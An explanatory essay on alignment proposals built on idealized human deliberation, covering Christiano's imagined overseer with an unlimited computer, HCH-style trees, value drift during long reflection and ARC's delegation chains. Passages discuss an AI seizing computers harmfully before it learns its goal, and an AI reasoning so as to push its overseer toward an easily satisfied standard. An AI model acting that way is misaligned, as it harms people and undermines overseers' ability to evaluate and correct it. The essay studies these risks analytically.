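The model also covers running several copies on the same question. Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time, and half of those errors come from mistakes that all the copies share. Adding copies can reduce the other half, but the error rate never falls below 5%. Copies of Hugh share everything he misunderstands about himself when the tree begins. A single Hugh who keeps thinking might notice some of those misunderstandings after a few years.

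## What would an overseer do with years, or with no limit at all?

An overseer who thinks alone for years needs a place to work and tools to work with. Christiano described such an arrangement on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, in April 2012. Two years later he proposed Arthur, an AI that follows the judgment of an overseer, Hugh, who has a few hours to think. The person in the 2012 version has a computer with unlimited power and no deadline, so he can spend ten thousand years on a question if he thinks it deserves them.

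### H, T and a single number

H is a mathematical description of one particular person's brain. T is the environment H works in, an idealized computer with unlimited speed and memory that H operates through a terminal. T isn't a length of time. When a reader worried that so powerful a computer might alter H to explain something to him, Christiano answered that T only has to run simple programs, as a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would.

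The description H is roughly the simplest model that fits data about a real person, such as brain scans or records of how he responds to what he sees. Minds may be fragile, so that a slightly wrong description gives a broken person. Christiano thinks this would make an accurate description easier to find, because a broken model predicts the real person badly and a few more observations rule it out.

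H works for as long as he likes and then outputs one number between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

An AI's actions in the real world can affect the number that comes out of an imaginary computer, because H can use unlimited computing power to simulate worlds like ours, find the AI in them and watch how it behaves. He might output 0.9 if it helps people and 0 if it starts a war. The real AI runs the same program as the simulated one, so when it decides how to act, it also settles what H will see.

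This means H doesn't have to write down a theory of value, and he can use the number to get the AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent. Christiano wanted that flexibility because nobody knew what form a correct statement of human values would take. One reader still doubted that a single number could be enough, because he thought no self-contained description could capture what people value in the world and an AI would have to keep making observations.

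Another reader worried that if H studies the AI closely enough to predict it, the AI might reason in ways that push H towards a standard that is easy to satisfy. The reply was that H shouldn't run the AI inside T until he knows how to do it safely, just as he shouldn't run any other dangerous program there. The reader accepted this. But H eventually has to examine the AI in order to score it, so avoiding this influence depends a good deal on how careful he is.

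### The case for so much time

Christiano's main reason for the arrangement was that people in 2012 faced the threat of catastrophe and had little time for philosophy. He thought they should concentrate on staying alive and delegate the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". An imagined person fits that description because his ten thousand years use none of our time.

The time would be useful because some questions about value may have answers that nobody has reached yet. In a later discussion with Christiano, a researcher gave the example of an alien species that considers red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent. The aliens disagree about whether blue cubes are sacred or abhorrent, and many aren't sure. If they would all conclude, given enough time, that blue cubes are sacred, then an AI could get an answer from their eventual opinion that it couldn't get from their present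 ones. Human disagreements about how much animal suffering matters, or whether it is good to create additional happy people, may be similar, and few people would expect to settle them in an afternoon.

Christiano's post imagines a person who has a hundred years to think. A reader pictured spending those years locked in a box, deciding whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer, and said he might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with T wouldn't be in a cell, and that one of the first things he would do is build himself a very pleasant place to work. He could then create colleagues, such as copies of himself, emulations of other people, or people he finds in simulated worlds like Earth. Together they could spend centuries developing better methods before anyone attempted the question. The next section considers whether boredom, procrastination or changed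 motives would spoil the answer.

Setting up this community might be the hardest part. The first person has to create everyone else, organize them to work productively, and keep everyone's values, including his own, from shifting in the process. One reader thought this was far too much for one person. Another pointed out that a simulation of Earth detailed enough to supply colleagues would also contain Earth's wars and plagues, and that a decent person might refuse to run it. The community could also have interests of its own. If the right values turn out to be partly selfish, its members might score the AI on what it does for them and neglect the people outside the simulation.

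If H starts a program on his computer that never finishes, he may never output a number. Christiano suggested stopping any program after, say, a million years, but he ultimately wanted H to be able to run programs of any length, which rules out a fixed cutoff. No general method can tell in advance which programs will finish. A reader proposed adding an instruction to T that reports whether a given program will finish. An imaginary computer could carry out this instruction even though no real one could, but the AI would then have to reason about an even stranger machine.

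H might also search through every possible world for the one that looks best to him, with the same risk as Hugh's search for the best plan with the box J. The likely winner is what *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* calls a marketing world, one in which everything exists to impress whoever inspects it. A good world would tend to lose, because people there don't advertise their happiness to possible observers. A thousand more years of inspection wouldn't necessarily help H, because a search that large can also find worlds that would still look good after a thousand years of inspection. He would do better to compare a modest number of worlds that he had reason to think were good.

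### Pursuing a goal that nobody can compute

No AI could run H and T, since T is unlimited. The AI has to estimate H's number by reasoning about it, much as Arthur estimates Hugh's rating. Christiano argued that this would be enough to start with. If people can tell that H would object to torture, then an AI that reasons as well as people do can also tell, and will avoid torture long before it understands the rest of H's views.

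A reader challenged this argument with an example from cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from some data, and in practice nobody can recover the data from it. Suppose the AI's designers replace the brain scans in H's definition with their hash and an instruction to try every possible set of scans until one matches. T can do that easily. The definition still picks out the same person, who still objects to torture. But the AI can't recover the scans, so it can't learn anything about him from the definition alone. A goal can therefore have an obvious verdict that the AI has no way to infer.

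The real proposal would include the scans themselves, so the example only shows that the inference isn't guaranteed. Christiano replied that even if the AI couldn't make the inference from the definition, it could notice that humans are good at predicting other humans, and copy their methods or ask them. The reader doubted that an early AI would have enough computing power to turn brain scans into a usable model of a person. He also didn't see what it could ask, since nobody knew how to define torture formally.

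Part of this worry is outdated. Today's language models learn what people think of torture from human writing, without brain scans. But they have no examples of verdicts reached after ten thousand years of deliberation, just as Arthur would have none reached after fifty. Long deliberation matters most where its verdict differs from ordinary opinion, but an AI is least able to predict those verdicts and so, as with the diamond, least able to act on them. A very long deliberation does have the advantage over a short one of giving the AI something to aim at as its abilities grow.

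The amount of computation the deliberation requires causes a related difficulty. Let C be the number of computing steps needed to run H's whole deliberation. The usual way of classifying problems, which Hubinger's proofs also relied on, ignores C, so a problem that takes n² + C steps counts as easy no matter how large C is. The researcher with the alien example pointed out that an AI with such a goal might in theory be able to improve itself without limit but take an impossibly long time to become useful.

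The AI therefore needs a way to estimate the result in far fewer than C steps. If there were a general shortcut for estimating the results of exponentially long computations, the number of steps would grow only as some power of the number of digits in C. If C were 10³⁰, which has 31 digits, and the power were three, the estimate would take about 30,000 steps. The researcher thought that such a shortcut probably doesn't exist, and saw nothing in the structure of H's deliberation that would make a special one possible. People predict each other without simulating neurons, which suggests that there is some structure, though most of their practice is with decisions that take minutes or days. Christiano agreed that no known technique could build an AI to pursue a goal defined in this abstract way. He considered the approach a backup at best, in case nobody found a method that gives the AI more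 direct feedback.

### What the AI does in the meantime

At first, an AI with this goal doesn't know what people value, only that H's number will reflect those values. More computers would help it estimate the number whatever H turns out to want, so it might gather them in ways that harm people before it has worked out that H would mind. One reader imagined it using up the universe to run the calculation. Another coined the name "eventually-Friendly AI" for systems like this, which may be dangerous until they work out their goal.

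Some readers were less alarmed. One argued that an AI clever enough to work out that taking over the world would raise H's number could also work out that it should do so without hurting anyone. He was more worried that an AI with realistic computing power would fail to do anything. The first group answered that other designs might include some technical understanding of human values from the start, which could restrain them early on.

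In one variant that readers discussed, the AI actually runs a team of emulated researchers for N cycles, which takes real time and real machines, and then hands control to whatever they have decided. A larger N gives the team longer to get the answer right, but it also gives the AI longer to act with nobody's values to guide it. Christiano's original version avoids this trade-off because the deliberation is only imagined.

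### Doing without the thinker

Some critics thought the imagined thinker was an evasion. One compared the plan to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon whose inhabitants would work on global warming. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that Christiano set out to formalize the extrapolation of human values but formalized only how to hand that job safely to a group of uploads (people emulated on computers). The essay would have scientists identify how humans make decisions, improve that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to an AI as its values. Defenders replied to the moon comparison that nobody has to create the uploads, because the AI only reasons about what they would conclude.

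The researcher with the aliens wanted to infer people's values from their behaviour. In his example, a sick person is 90% sure that homeopathic pills work better than ordinary medicine, then learns that a trial favoured ordinary medicine. If he has no time to think, he fails to connect the trial with his belief and takes the homeopathic pill, but with time he makes the connection and takes ordinary medicine. A program that models both situations could infer that he wants whichever pill works, and would give him ordinary medicine even if he usually chooses homeopathic pills. It would infer what he'd choose after long thought without anyone having to specify the room, the computer or the number of years.

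Christiano asked how this would work for a committee whose members haven't yet found a good compromise. Their decisions so far don't contain the compromise, and he couldn't see how a program would recover it except by predicting the committee's deliberation. The blue cubes raise the same problem. Another participant listed several ways to find out what the aliens would decide, and the researcher agreed that the closest to his own method was to upload some of them and simulate them until they had an answer. So inference from behaviour may work well when people have a clear aim and are mistaken about facts, as with the pills, but when a question is still open, somebody has to do the thinking or predict how it would go.

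### Humanity's own long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would like humanity to do the thinking itself. They have argued that people should first make the risk of extinction and similar disasters very low, then work out what is valuable before doing anything ambitious and irreversible with the universe's resources. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* gives proposed lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years that MacAskill suggested in a 2018 interview. In another account, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, which he considers almost nothing if humanity may last for billions of years.

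Unlike H's deliberation, this one would really happen, so nobody would have to predict its outcome, and its participants would live with the results. It would also be collective. Ten billion people thinking for 10,000 years adds up to 100 trillion years of thought, about 30 million times as much as the ten-level tree of copies in the earlier example. But unless people come to live much longer, none of them would think for more than a lifetime. At 25 years to a generation, the work would pass through 400 generations, and each would have to learn what earlier ones had found. Even the longest deliberation considered here would therefore consist of fairly short stretches with handovers between them.

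One objection is that humanity couldn't secure itself first and reflect afterward. According to the EA Forum, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have argued that nearly eliminating the risk of disaster would itself require large, irreversible decisions about settling space, governing the world and enhancing human minds, which are the decisions the reflection is supposed to inform. H doesn't have this problem, because nothing in our world has to stop while he thinks.

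Another critic argued that a pause would make people worse at thinking. In war, trade and engineering, people suffer for their false beliefs. A firm that misunderstands its customers, for example, goes bankrupt. If a long reflection removed most of these pressures, the ideas that spread would tend to be pleasant ones, or ones that make doubters ashamed. Without economic growth, people would also compete for a fixed stock of resources, and they would use moral arguments to get a larger share. The critic relies mainly on historical comparisons, such as Japan's centuries of isolation, which he says produced no great advance. These are weak evidence about a world with far better technology. Still, the argument applies more strongly to H, because he is fed regardless of the quality of his ideas.

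MacAskill gives a partial answer in *What We Owe the Future*. He wants the reflecting world to contain many different societies with fairly free migration between them, because where people move is some evidence of which society is better. The critic replied that migration can mislead. A society that has no children and relies on newcomers from a neighbour with a high birth rate might look better than that neighbour, although it couldn't exist without it. MacAskill also considers rules to prevent any one country from becoming too populous, which could stop people from moving where they prefer.

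More recently, MacAskill has emphasized the conditions for good collective choices. His *Better Futures* series is about how to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as a complement to preventing extinction. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) calls his goal "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards outcomes close to the best possible. Such a society would face very little risk of catastrophe, contain a wide range of moral views, keep its options open and make collective decisions thoughtfully. None of these conditions specifies a number of years, and a society could meet them while it kept growing and building. This somewhat weakens the objection about two separate stages, but people would still have to judge which actions close off options for good.

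Others who have discussed viatopia argue that reflection should be very thorough because many considerations multiply together to determine how good the future is. Suppose there are ten considerations, and each one that society gets wrong halves the value of the future. Five mistakes would then leave only a thirty-second of the possible value. If each consideration instead contributed a tenth of the value independently, five mistakes would leave half. The case for settling all ten before acting is much stronger if the losses multiply, and whether they do is one of the questions a long reflection would have to answer.

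## Does long reflection drift away from the person it serves?

H, Christiano's imagined thinker with the unlimited computer, could spend ten thousand years on a question and return an answer that the real person behind him would find repellent. In his 2014 essay on Arthur and Hugh, Christiano listed changes in the overseer's motives among his three biggest concerns. He thought the problem "particularly severe" for H, whose situation is so unlike ordinary life. A change counts as drift if the person served would not accept it as an improvement. Drift could happen in several different ways, some of which might take decades and others only a few hours.

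### Discovering that you are imaginary

H's computer finishes any calculation at once, however long. No real computer does that, so he will soon work out that his situation is hypothetical. Christiano accepted this when readers discussed the 2012 proposal, and added that discovering the same about himself would change his views on how much hypothetical people matter.

This could spoil H's verdict. He is as sure as anyone that he has feelings, so he may decide that imaginary people count as much as real ones, and score the AI by what it does for the imaginary ones. He may also lose interest in the real world, which he can never visit, or come to believe that he is living in somebody's simulation and spend his time guessing what its owner wants.

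The imagined Hugh's new belief, that he is imaginary, is true. When he reads the lease and finds the repair clause, he learns something that also holds for the real Hugh, who would want Arthur to use it. But "I am imaginary" holds only for the imagined Hugh, so conclusions that rest on it may be right for him and useless to the real Hugh, who has to live in the flat. Shortening the deliberation only partly protects against this, since he might notice on the first morning that he is imaginary. A normal-looking room probably helps more, which is one reason to have him spend his imagined hours at his own desk.

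### Boredom, spite and illness

The reader who objected that a thinker locked in a box might answer wrongly out of spite also thought the thinker might become mentally ill after the first ten years. He argued that the obvious remedies have side effects. Designers can't simply cut out the parts of the brain behind resentment and boredom. If they provide entertainment, the thinker may ignore the question, or the entertainment may change his values. If they end the simulation as soon as the thinker answers, he may think mostly about his own death, and he would have an excellent reason never to answer.

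The pleasant workplace and colleagues that Christiano offered in reply would probably deal with the spite, but company also has its own effects, which Lukas Gloor discusses in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. Years alone could bring loneliness and boredom that affect the outcome. But companions also influence a person, who may want to impress them or may grow more sympathetic to the values of people he loves. Hugh may reach different conclusions with his sister than with twelve philosophers, even if he stays well in both cases.

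Gloor also warns that a strange environment and a very long stay could cause a breakdown, or lead someone to settle impulsively on some set of values just to be done with it. Outsiders could not easily spot this, because someone who stops because he can't bear another year still hands over a finished answer, as a satisfied person would.

### Pleasure on demand

H's computer can also simulate any experience he likes. Another worry from the 2012 discussion was that this could start innocently, with H creating an attractive companion, and escalate until he put off the question indefinitely. Gloor describes a similar trap, in which someone asks an AI assistant for a virtual experiment on how much pleasure makes up for how much pain, and centuries later is still in the pleasure simulations, having forgotten many of his ideals.

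If H never comes back, the AI gets no answer, but it might be worse if he came back and sincerely reported that such pleasure was the highest good. Carlsmith imagines machines that induce bliss and regularly convince their users of this, because the brain receives such a strong reward signal. He adds that the signal is no different in kind from the one people get from travel, good food or falling in love. Gloor's version is a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it, and they might experience this as being persuaded of a moral theory about sweets.

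### Nothing left to fight for

Reflection could also change a person by making life too peaceful. Gloor starts from an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares about why some people devote themselves to improving the world. Soares thinks they need a kind of desperation, which comes from realizing that they would gladly spend their lives on the world's hundredth biggest problem if there weren't 99 bigger ones.

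In many imagined reflections, the outside world is paused. The thinker has no poor people to help, no factory farms to close and no deadline to meet, and he is no longer ill or poor himself. Gloor argues that such a person is less likely to build an identity around solving an urgent problem. The work would feel less like a mission and more like writing the novel he had long meant to write.

Suppose the real Hugh gives a tenth of his salary to a malaria charity because children are dying this week. An imagined Hugh spends twenty years reflecting in a quiet house where no children are dying. He still agrees that preventing malaria is good, but it no longer feels urgent, and when he tells Arthur how to spend the money, he divides it between malaria and the opera. He has learned nothing new about either. The real Hugh would probably feel that the imagined Hugh had forgotten something. But the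 calm might also help if panic had led the real Hugh to give to a badly run charity. Gloor lists the loss of urgency among the judgment calls in setting up a reflection, separately from pitfalls, such as addiction, that people should avoid.

Removing competition raises a similar difficulty. Gloor quotes the researcher Wei Dai, who points out that human discussion is closely tied to competing for resources and showing off one's intelligence, loyalty or wealth. People freed from this might reason more honestly, but their values might also become more extreme, because competition may stop them from adopting values they lack the motivation to live by day to day. The critic of the long reflection had the same fear about beliefs, that a pause would let false ones survive.

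### What more time does to the risk

Suppose Hugh has a 2% chance of drifting in any one year of solitary reflection, though nobody knows the real figure. His chance of going T years without drifting is 0.98 to the power T, which is 98% for one year, 36% for fifty years and under 2% for two hundred. His risk of drifting in a single day is about 1 in 18,000.

If 18,000 copies of Hugh in a tree each think for one day, the chance that at least one of them drifts is 64%, the same as for one Hugh thinking for fifty years. But drift in the tree would usually affect only one copy among thousands, and the others might not pass on its answer, whereas the lone Hugh gives the verdict himself.

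This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every day, but the mechanisms above suggest that it varies. Loneliness builds up over months, so it would never affect a copy who works for one day. But a copy could discover in the first hour that they are imaginary, and then all 18,000 copies would discover it. Short steps therefore protect well against slow drift but hardly at all against fast drift.

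Hugh could also end up far from where he started without any dramatic event, because the order in which he meets ideas matters. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical job in Delaware. He moves there with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Had he met somebody else, he would have read other books and made other friends. Carlsmith suspects that even a person who eventually learned everything might reach very different values depending on what he learned first. For H, who has to create his surroundings from nothing, small early choices could have large effects. If two runs of the same reflection end in different places, it is hard to call either result the one that Hugh "would" reach. Gloor calls such values "under-defined".

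A wise H might foresee all this and guard against it. But one critic pointed out that H could think of a particular danger only after he had altered himself, when it might no longer look like a danger to him.

### How does drift differ from learning?

Reflection is meant to produce some changes of mind. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betty feels passionately about a cause only because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice, and she would drop it if she understood this. Most people would say that Betty, in dropping the cause, had learned something. A designer who wants to allow this change and prevent the others needs a way to tell them apart, but each of the three obvious tests fails in some cases.

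One test for drift is whether the person who started the deliberation would endorse the change. This works well for the repair clause, which the real Hugh would be grateful to have pointed out. It works badly when he can't understand what has happened. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns to compute something the ordinary Carlsmith has no concept of. The larger version says that it's a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, and that it probably isn't conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, which the larger version calls a ridiculously severe mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith is right to refuse if the larger version has gone mad, but he would refuse just as firmly if it had discovered something wonderful.

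The same test can also approve bad changes. Some people would happily choose a procedure that locked in their beliefs early and kept them from learning better. Others are torn about how they should reflect, so their answer might depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather. And if Hugh's present opinions about good reflection are final, nothing can correct them, though they may be as mistaken as his other opinions. Asking what Hugh would endorse if he knew more doesn't help, because answering that requires imagining another reflection.

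Under a second test, a change is acceptable only if it came from facts and arguments. This rules out changes caused by blows to the head, boredom or irresistible sweets. It also rules out some changes that many people would approve of. Denny, another of Carlsmith's characters, is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows the money could save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he vividly imagined those lives, he would give the money away, without having learned a new fact or heard a new argument.

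The test accepts the novel from the lease discussion, which contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. Carlsmith considers refining the test to distrust any influence that could have convinced you of anything, as a gifted orator might. But this would cast doubt on people's attachment to their hometowns, since they grow attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The refined test could also accept a dangerous idea that persuades people only because of its content.

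A deeper difficulty for long deliberations is that, on the view Carlsmith examines, people can't learn from facts about the world what to want for its own sake. He concludes that even complete information would leave a person with the same conflicts among his values. The imagined Hugh ran out of facts about the flat in the first few weeks, so this test gives little guidance after that. Anyone applying it would have to reject nearly everything he concluded in the next fifty years or find some other reason to trust it.

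The remaining test is whether the later person endorses the change. An addict who wishes he had never started fails it, but a contented addict passes. So does someone brainwashed into devoting himself to paperclips, since he is grateful to have been led to what he now considers the right goal.

Designers could require a change to pass more than one test, but that would block even more of the learning. They could also ask whether the real Hugh would recognize the later Hugh as himself, which is closer to the original worry. But psychologists have found that when people judge changes in somebody else, they tend to count improvements, but not declines, as part of that person's true self. If Hugh judges his later self the same way, his answer will depend partly on whether he approves of the later Hugh. Two people could then agree on every fact about how a change came about and still disagree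 about whether it was drift.

### The case for letting the overseer change

Some people think the greater danger is an overseer who can't change. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* discusses someone who wants to simply give an AI liberal democratic values because those values are good, and raises the question of how the ancient Greeks could have avoided making their own mistakes permanent if they had programmed an AI. Many of them took slavery for granted. The first known unequivocal condemnation of it is in a sermon that Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop, gave in 379 CE. If a Greek overseer had begun to doubt slavery in the fortieth year of his reflection, a designer watching for drift might have ended the session.

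Gloor makes the same case more generally. Moral attitudes have changed enormously, most people regard most of the changes as progress, and intelligent, decent people have often failed to see a moral catastrophe around them. Unless people today have reached the limit of moral understanding, the views of a better-informed future should surprise them too. On this view, a conclusion that shocks the real Hugh may be what he needed from the deliberation, which would have little value if it could never shock him.

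The history supports a solitary thinker less than it seems to. Slavery became unacceptable through centuries of argument, revolt, politics and war among millions of people, and it's hard to say how much of that H could reproduce at his terminal. One commenter on Christiano's work thought that an individual deliberating in isolation was highly likely to get stuck or go badly wrong, and that groups often do so too. Civilization seems to make progress in the very long run, but he called the process fragile at best and said nobody knew how to reproduce it artificially. The people who judge these changes to be progress also already hold the new values, so their judgment is open to the objection that later selves tend to approve of whatever produced them.

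How much a person stands to gain from long reflection depends on how settled his views are. Gloor argues that people who feel undecided lose nothing by deferring to further reflection, whereas someone with a firm and well-considered conviction could lose something he cares about. Hugh has no strong opinion about which part of the city to live in, so long reflection on that can do him little harm. But if he is certain that he must look after his mother, he has reason to worry about a procedure that might change his mind.

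### Does a wiser self have the right to decide?

Carlsmith's main argument goes beyond testing for drift. He denies that an idealized self has automatic authority over the actual one, even if the idealization went exactly as planned. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self. That he would become a Voldemort under certain conditions is one more fact about the world, and he still has to choose how to respond to it. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog, Fido, should consult a godlike being that used to be Fido and, if that seems strange, what makes people different.

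Joe Carlsmith's thought experiment in "On the limits of idealized values" bears directly on how long an overseer should think. He likes to imagine consulting a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience and can go anywhere in space and time. The ghost isn't much smarter than he is and can't alter its own mind, and he trusts it more because of these limits. He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, experiment on itself and build a civilization of ghosts. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to them. As they grow stranger, he still wishes them well but becomes less confident in their values. Eventually, whether they have gone wrong no longer seems to him a question with an answer to discover, and he would simply have to decide whether to follow them.

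On this view, reflection deserves more trust as it continues, up to a point, and then less. Carlsmith judges the drift by how alien the ghosts have become and doesn't give a number of years. Christiano makes a similar point in a comment on the essay. He thinks deferring to an idealized self is a useful rule for people who are too busy fending off disaster to work out what is good. But he expects the simple version to lose its value quickly once the idealization has fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, leaving people with hard questions about which idealization is best.

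Carlsmith can listen to his ghosts and then make up his own mind, but the real Hugh never hears from the Hugh who thought for fifty years. Arthur predicts what that Hugh would decide and signs the lease. So whoever builds Arthur has already made the choice that Carlsmith says a person must make for himself. The objection is much weaker if Hugh picked the fifty-year setting knowing the results might baffle him, because Carlsmith allows people to choose which advisers to obey. It applies in full if a company picked the setting for a million customers who never saw it.

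### How much do people change in ten years?

Psychologists have studied how much people change over about ten years of ordinary life, and how well they predict it, but no experiment has put anyone through fifty years of uninterrupted reflection. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they expected to change in the next ten, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future, which Quoidbach and colleagues called the end of history illusion.

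If that's right, the real Hugh is a poor judge of how far an imagined Hugh might move. But the result can be read another way. Suppose 40-year-olds report changing by three points since they were 30, and 30-year-olds expect to change by one point by the time they are 40. The 30-year-olds may be underestimating future change, or the 40-year-olds may be exaggerating past change. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the study relied on people's memories of themselves instead of data on actual change. Later work has often done the same. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* asked people, in one sitting, to rate ten values, such as power and achievement, for today and either ten years ago or ten years ahead.

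Expecting little change may also be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected neither trait to change in the next ten. An earlier analysis of many studies found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. So for openness, at least, these people may just have known how the trait usually changes with age.

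*Personality traits are less stable than people think* offers a better test by comparing laypeople's beliefs about change with the results of long-term studies. For the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality, laypeople underestimated net change, the difference between start and finish, in 90% of comparisons. They underestimated cumulative change, which also counts movement that later reversed, in 100%. For measures of self and identity, the figures were only 14% and 36%. These are changes in group averages, which can look small when individuals move a long way in opposite directions. Still, the results suggest that people underestimate change in their personality much more often than change in how they see themselves, and the latter is probably closer to what an overseer's designers care about.

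People can also be wrong about which way their preferences have changed. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* tracked people's partner preferences over 13 years. Their preference for warmth and trustworthiness rose and their preference for vitality and attractiveness fell, and they noticed both changes. Their preference for status and resources also rose, but they believed it had fallen. They may have become better off without noticing how this shaped their expectations, or they may not have wanted to admit that money mattered. Even an honest overseer might not answer accurately if asked, after a long deliberation, whether his values have changed.

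### From a real decade to an imagined one

These studies don't give us a yearly risk of drift to replace the 2% placeholder above. They mostly concern personality and taste in partners, and moral convictions may be more or less stable than those. They cover 10 to 13 years, while H lasts ten thousand. They also don't separate change caused by thinking from change caused by events such as having children, losing parents, being promoted or developing health problems. An imagined Hugh in a quiet house might experience none of these events and so might change less than the real one. Or he might change more, because he would also lack the job, neighbours and family that remind the real Hugh what he cares about.

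The findings about self-knowledge probably apply better to an imagined Hugh, since he has the same memory and the same wish to think well of himself. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* notes that people's beliefs about how their values have changed can differ substantially from the actual changes and still influence what they think and do. A Hugh who wrongly believed that he had barely changed would have no reason to distrust his verdict.

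The real Hugh will also change during the lease. By the seventh year, when he can first leave the flat, he may have a family and a different idea of comfort. The Hugh who thought for one day didn't know this, so a short deliberation doesn't ensure that Arthur serves the man who will be living there. Fifty years of imagined thought wouldn't either, because the imagined Hugh would have grown older without the family. Arthur would do better to ask the real Hugh again in year seven.

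## Can a chain of small, approved steps prevent that drift?

Asking the real Hugh again in year seven suggests a way to deliberate for a long time without trusting a stranger. Today's Hugh could decide only who decides tomorrow, tomorrow's Hugh could decide who decides the day after, and so on for years. Each would have to trust only someone very like himself. Such a sequence is a delegation chain. The best-known version comes from an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, where Christiano and colleagues ask how people could steer a powerful AI if it answered their questions honestly.

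### Choosing who decides tomorrow

The appendix assumes that the AI gives honest answers to questions Hugh already understands, such as whether he will get dinner tomorrow. The AI can't usefully tell him how good the year 3000 will be, since he may lack the concepts to judge it.

So Hugh judges only the next 24 hours. Suppose Arthur is considering whether to lock the front door tonight. Each choice leads to a different Hugh tomorrow, and today's Hugh asks Arthur about both. If one of them missed a meal, he will probably prefer the other. From all the futures Arthur is considering, Hugh picks the person whose decisions he would most trust, H₁. Then H₁ picks H₂, H₂ picks H₃, and so on. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so Arthur predicts what H₁ would say. After a great many steps, Arthur takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

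The delegates are usually later versions of Hugh, but he may choose somebody wiser, or a successor if he is about to die. As the delegates learn more, they form opinions about the far future that today's Hugh couldn't.

Each step lasts about a day, as in some versions of HCH, but each Hugh in the chain starts where the last one stopped. After 18,000 handovers, the Hugh who makes the decision is about fifty years older, which has given him time to learn things that no one-day copy could, but also to drift.

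Arthur doesn't need to predict this man's opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues expect an AI to know almost nothing about what distant people will want, except that they won't want to be dead or powerless. So Arthur can keep Hugh safe, gather money and influence that would be useful for many purposes, and wait for later Hughs to decide how to use them. A hostile AI would similarly have to gather resources for future copies of itself, so an equally capable Arthur should manage it too. The plan also assumes that people are fairly easy to keep safe in the meantime, and that they will accept an AI that does only the basics while they make up their minds.

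### People who could be real

Asked by a reader why he had moved on from his 2012 proposal, Christiano said mainly that an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about H and his unlimited computer. The chain instead relies on simple predictions about people and on predictions that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway. He also had a concern he called more minor, that H's strange circumstances might lead H to bad conclusions, but it bears more directly on drift.

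The people in the chain live in the ordinary world, with an AI protecting them. Ideally, Christiano would like them to be indistinguishable from the people who will really exist, so that none of them concludes that he is an imaginary person whose job is to define an AI's goals.

The reader objected that the chain could run through futures the AI considers very unlikely. If each choice singles out a future with a one in ten chance, ten choices lead to a future with a chance of one in ten billion. An AI that wants power doesn't need to understand such futures, so it may be bad at predicting the people in them. Christiano replied that he meant delegates very similar to the people who will exist in the world the AI brings about, and that very alien delegates scared him too. The restriction is reasonable, but somebody has to impose it, because a rule that tells Hugh to pick his favourite from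 every possible future doesn't keep him to the likely ones. The ARC report mentions another danger in a footnote. When Hugh picks a favourite from so many candidates, the person who looks most trustworthy may be unusually likely to choose badly, so he might do better to delegate to a range of people.

The reader also asked how the last delegate could judge what today's Hugh should do, since he would be busy with his own life. If Arthur imagined a copy of the delegate in a virtual room and explained the situation, the copy would know he wasn't in the real world, which brings back the earlier problem. Christiano would instead ask each delegate only what he wants for his own future. If the AI can't provide it, that counts against the earlier actions that led there.

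He doubted that a strict version of this would work. Suppose the Hugh of year ten has married a neighbour he met at the flat. He may see clearly that signing the lease was a mistake, but if he says so, Arthur will choose a future in which they never meet.

### Ninety-nine percent, a hundred times

Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors at each handover could make the whole chain go wrong. They call this risk reasonable and essentially inevitable, because people already depend on a similar "bucket brigade". Everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hopes that the later person will choose well. That is true, but it shows only that the chain may be no worse than ordinary life, which changes people in ways their younger selves would have hated. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they act on, is more doubtful that an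 agent can trust its future self. It argues that the future self has no privileged status and is just another part of such an agent's environment.

Suppose each person in the chain would endorse 99% of what the next person wants, and the other 1% is drift. If every handover preserves 99% of what remained after the last one, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left after 100 handovers, even though each person would endorse nearly everything their successor wants. With one handover a day, that takes a little over three months.

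| Share preserved at each handover | After 100 handovers | After a year of daily handovers | After fifty years of daily handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 3% | almost nothing |
| 99.9% | 90% | 69% | almost nothing |
| 99.99% | 99% | 96% | 16% |

Other assumptions give other totals. If each handover spoils a different 1% of Hugh's original verdicts, none are left after 100 handovers. If the verdicts are all yes or no, and each handover reverses a random 1% of them, some will flip back, and after 100 handovers the last delegate agrees with the first on about 57%, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

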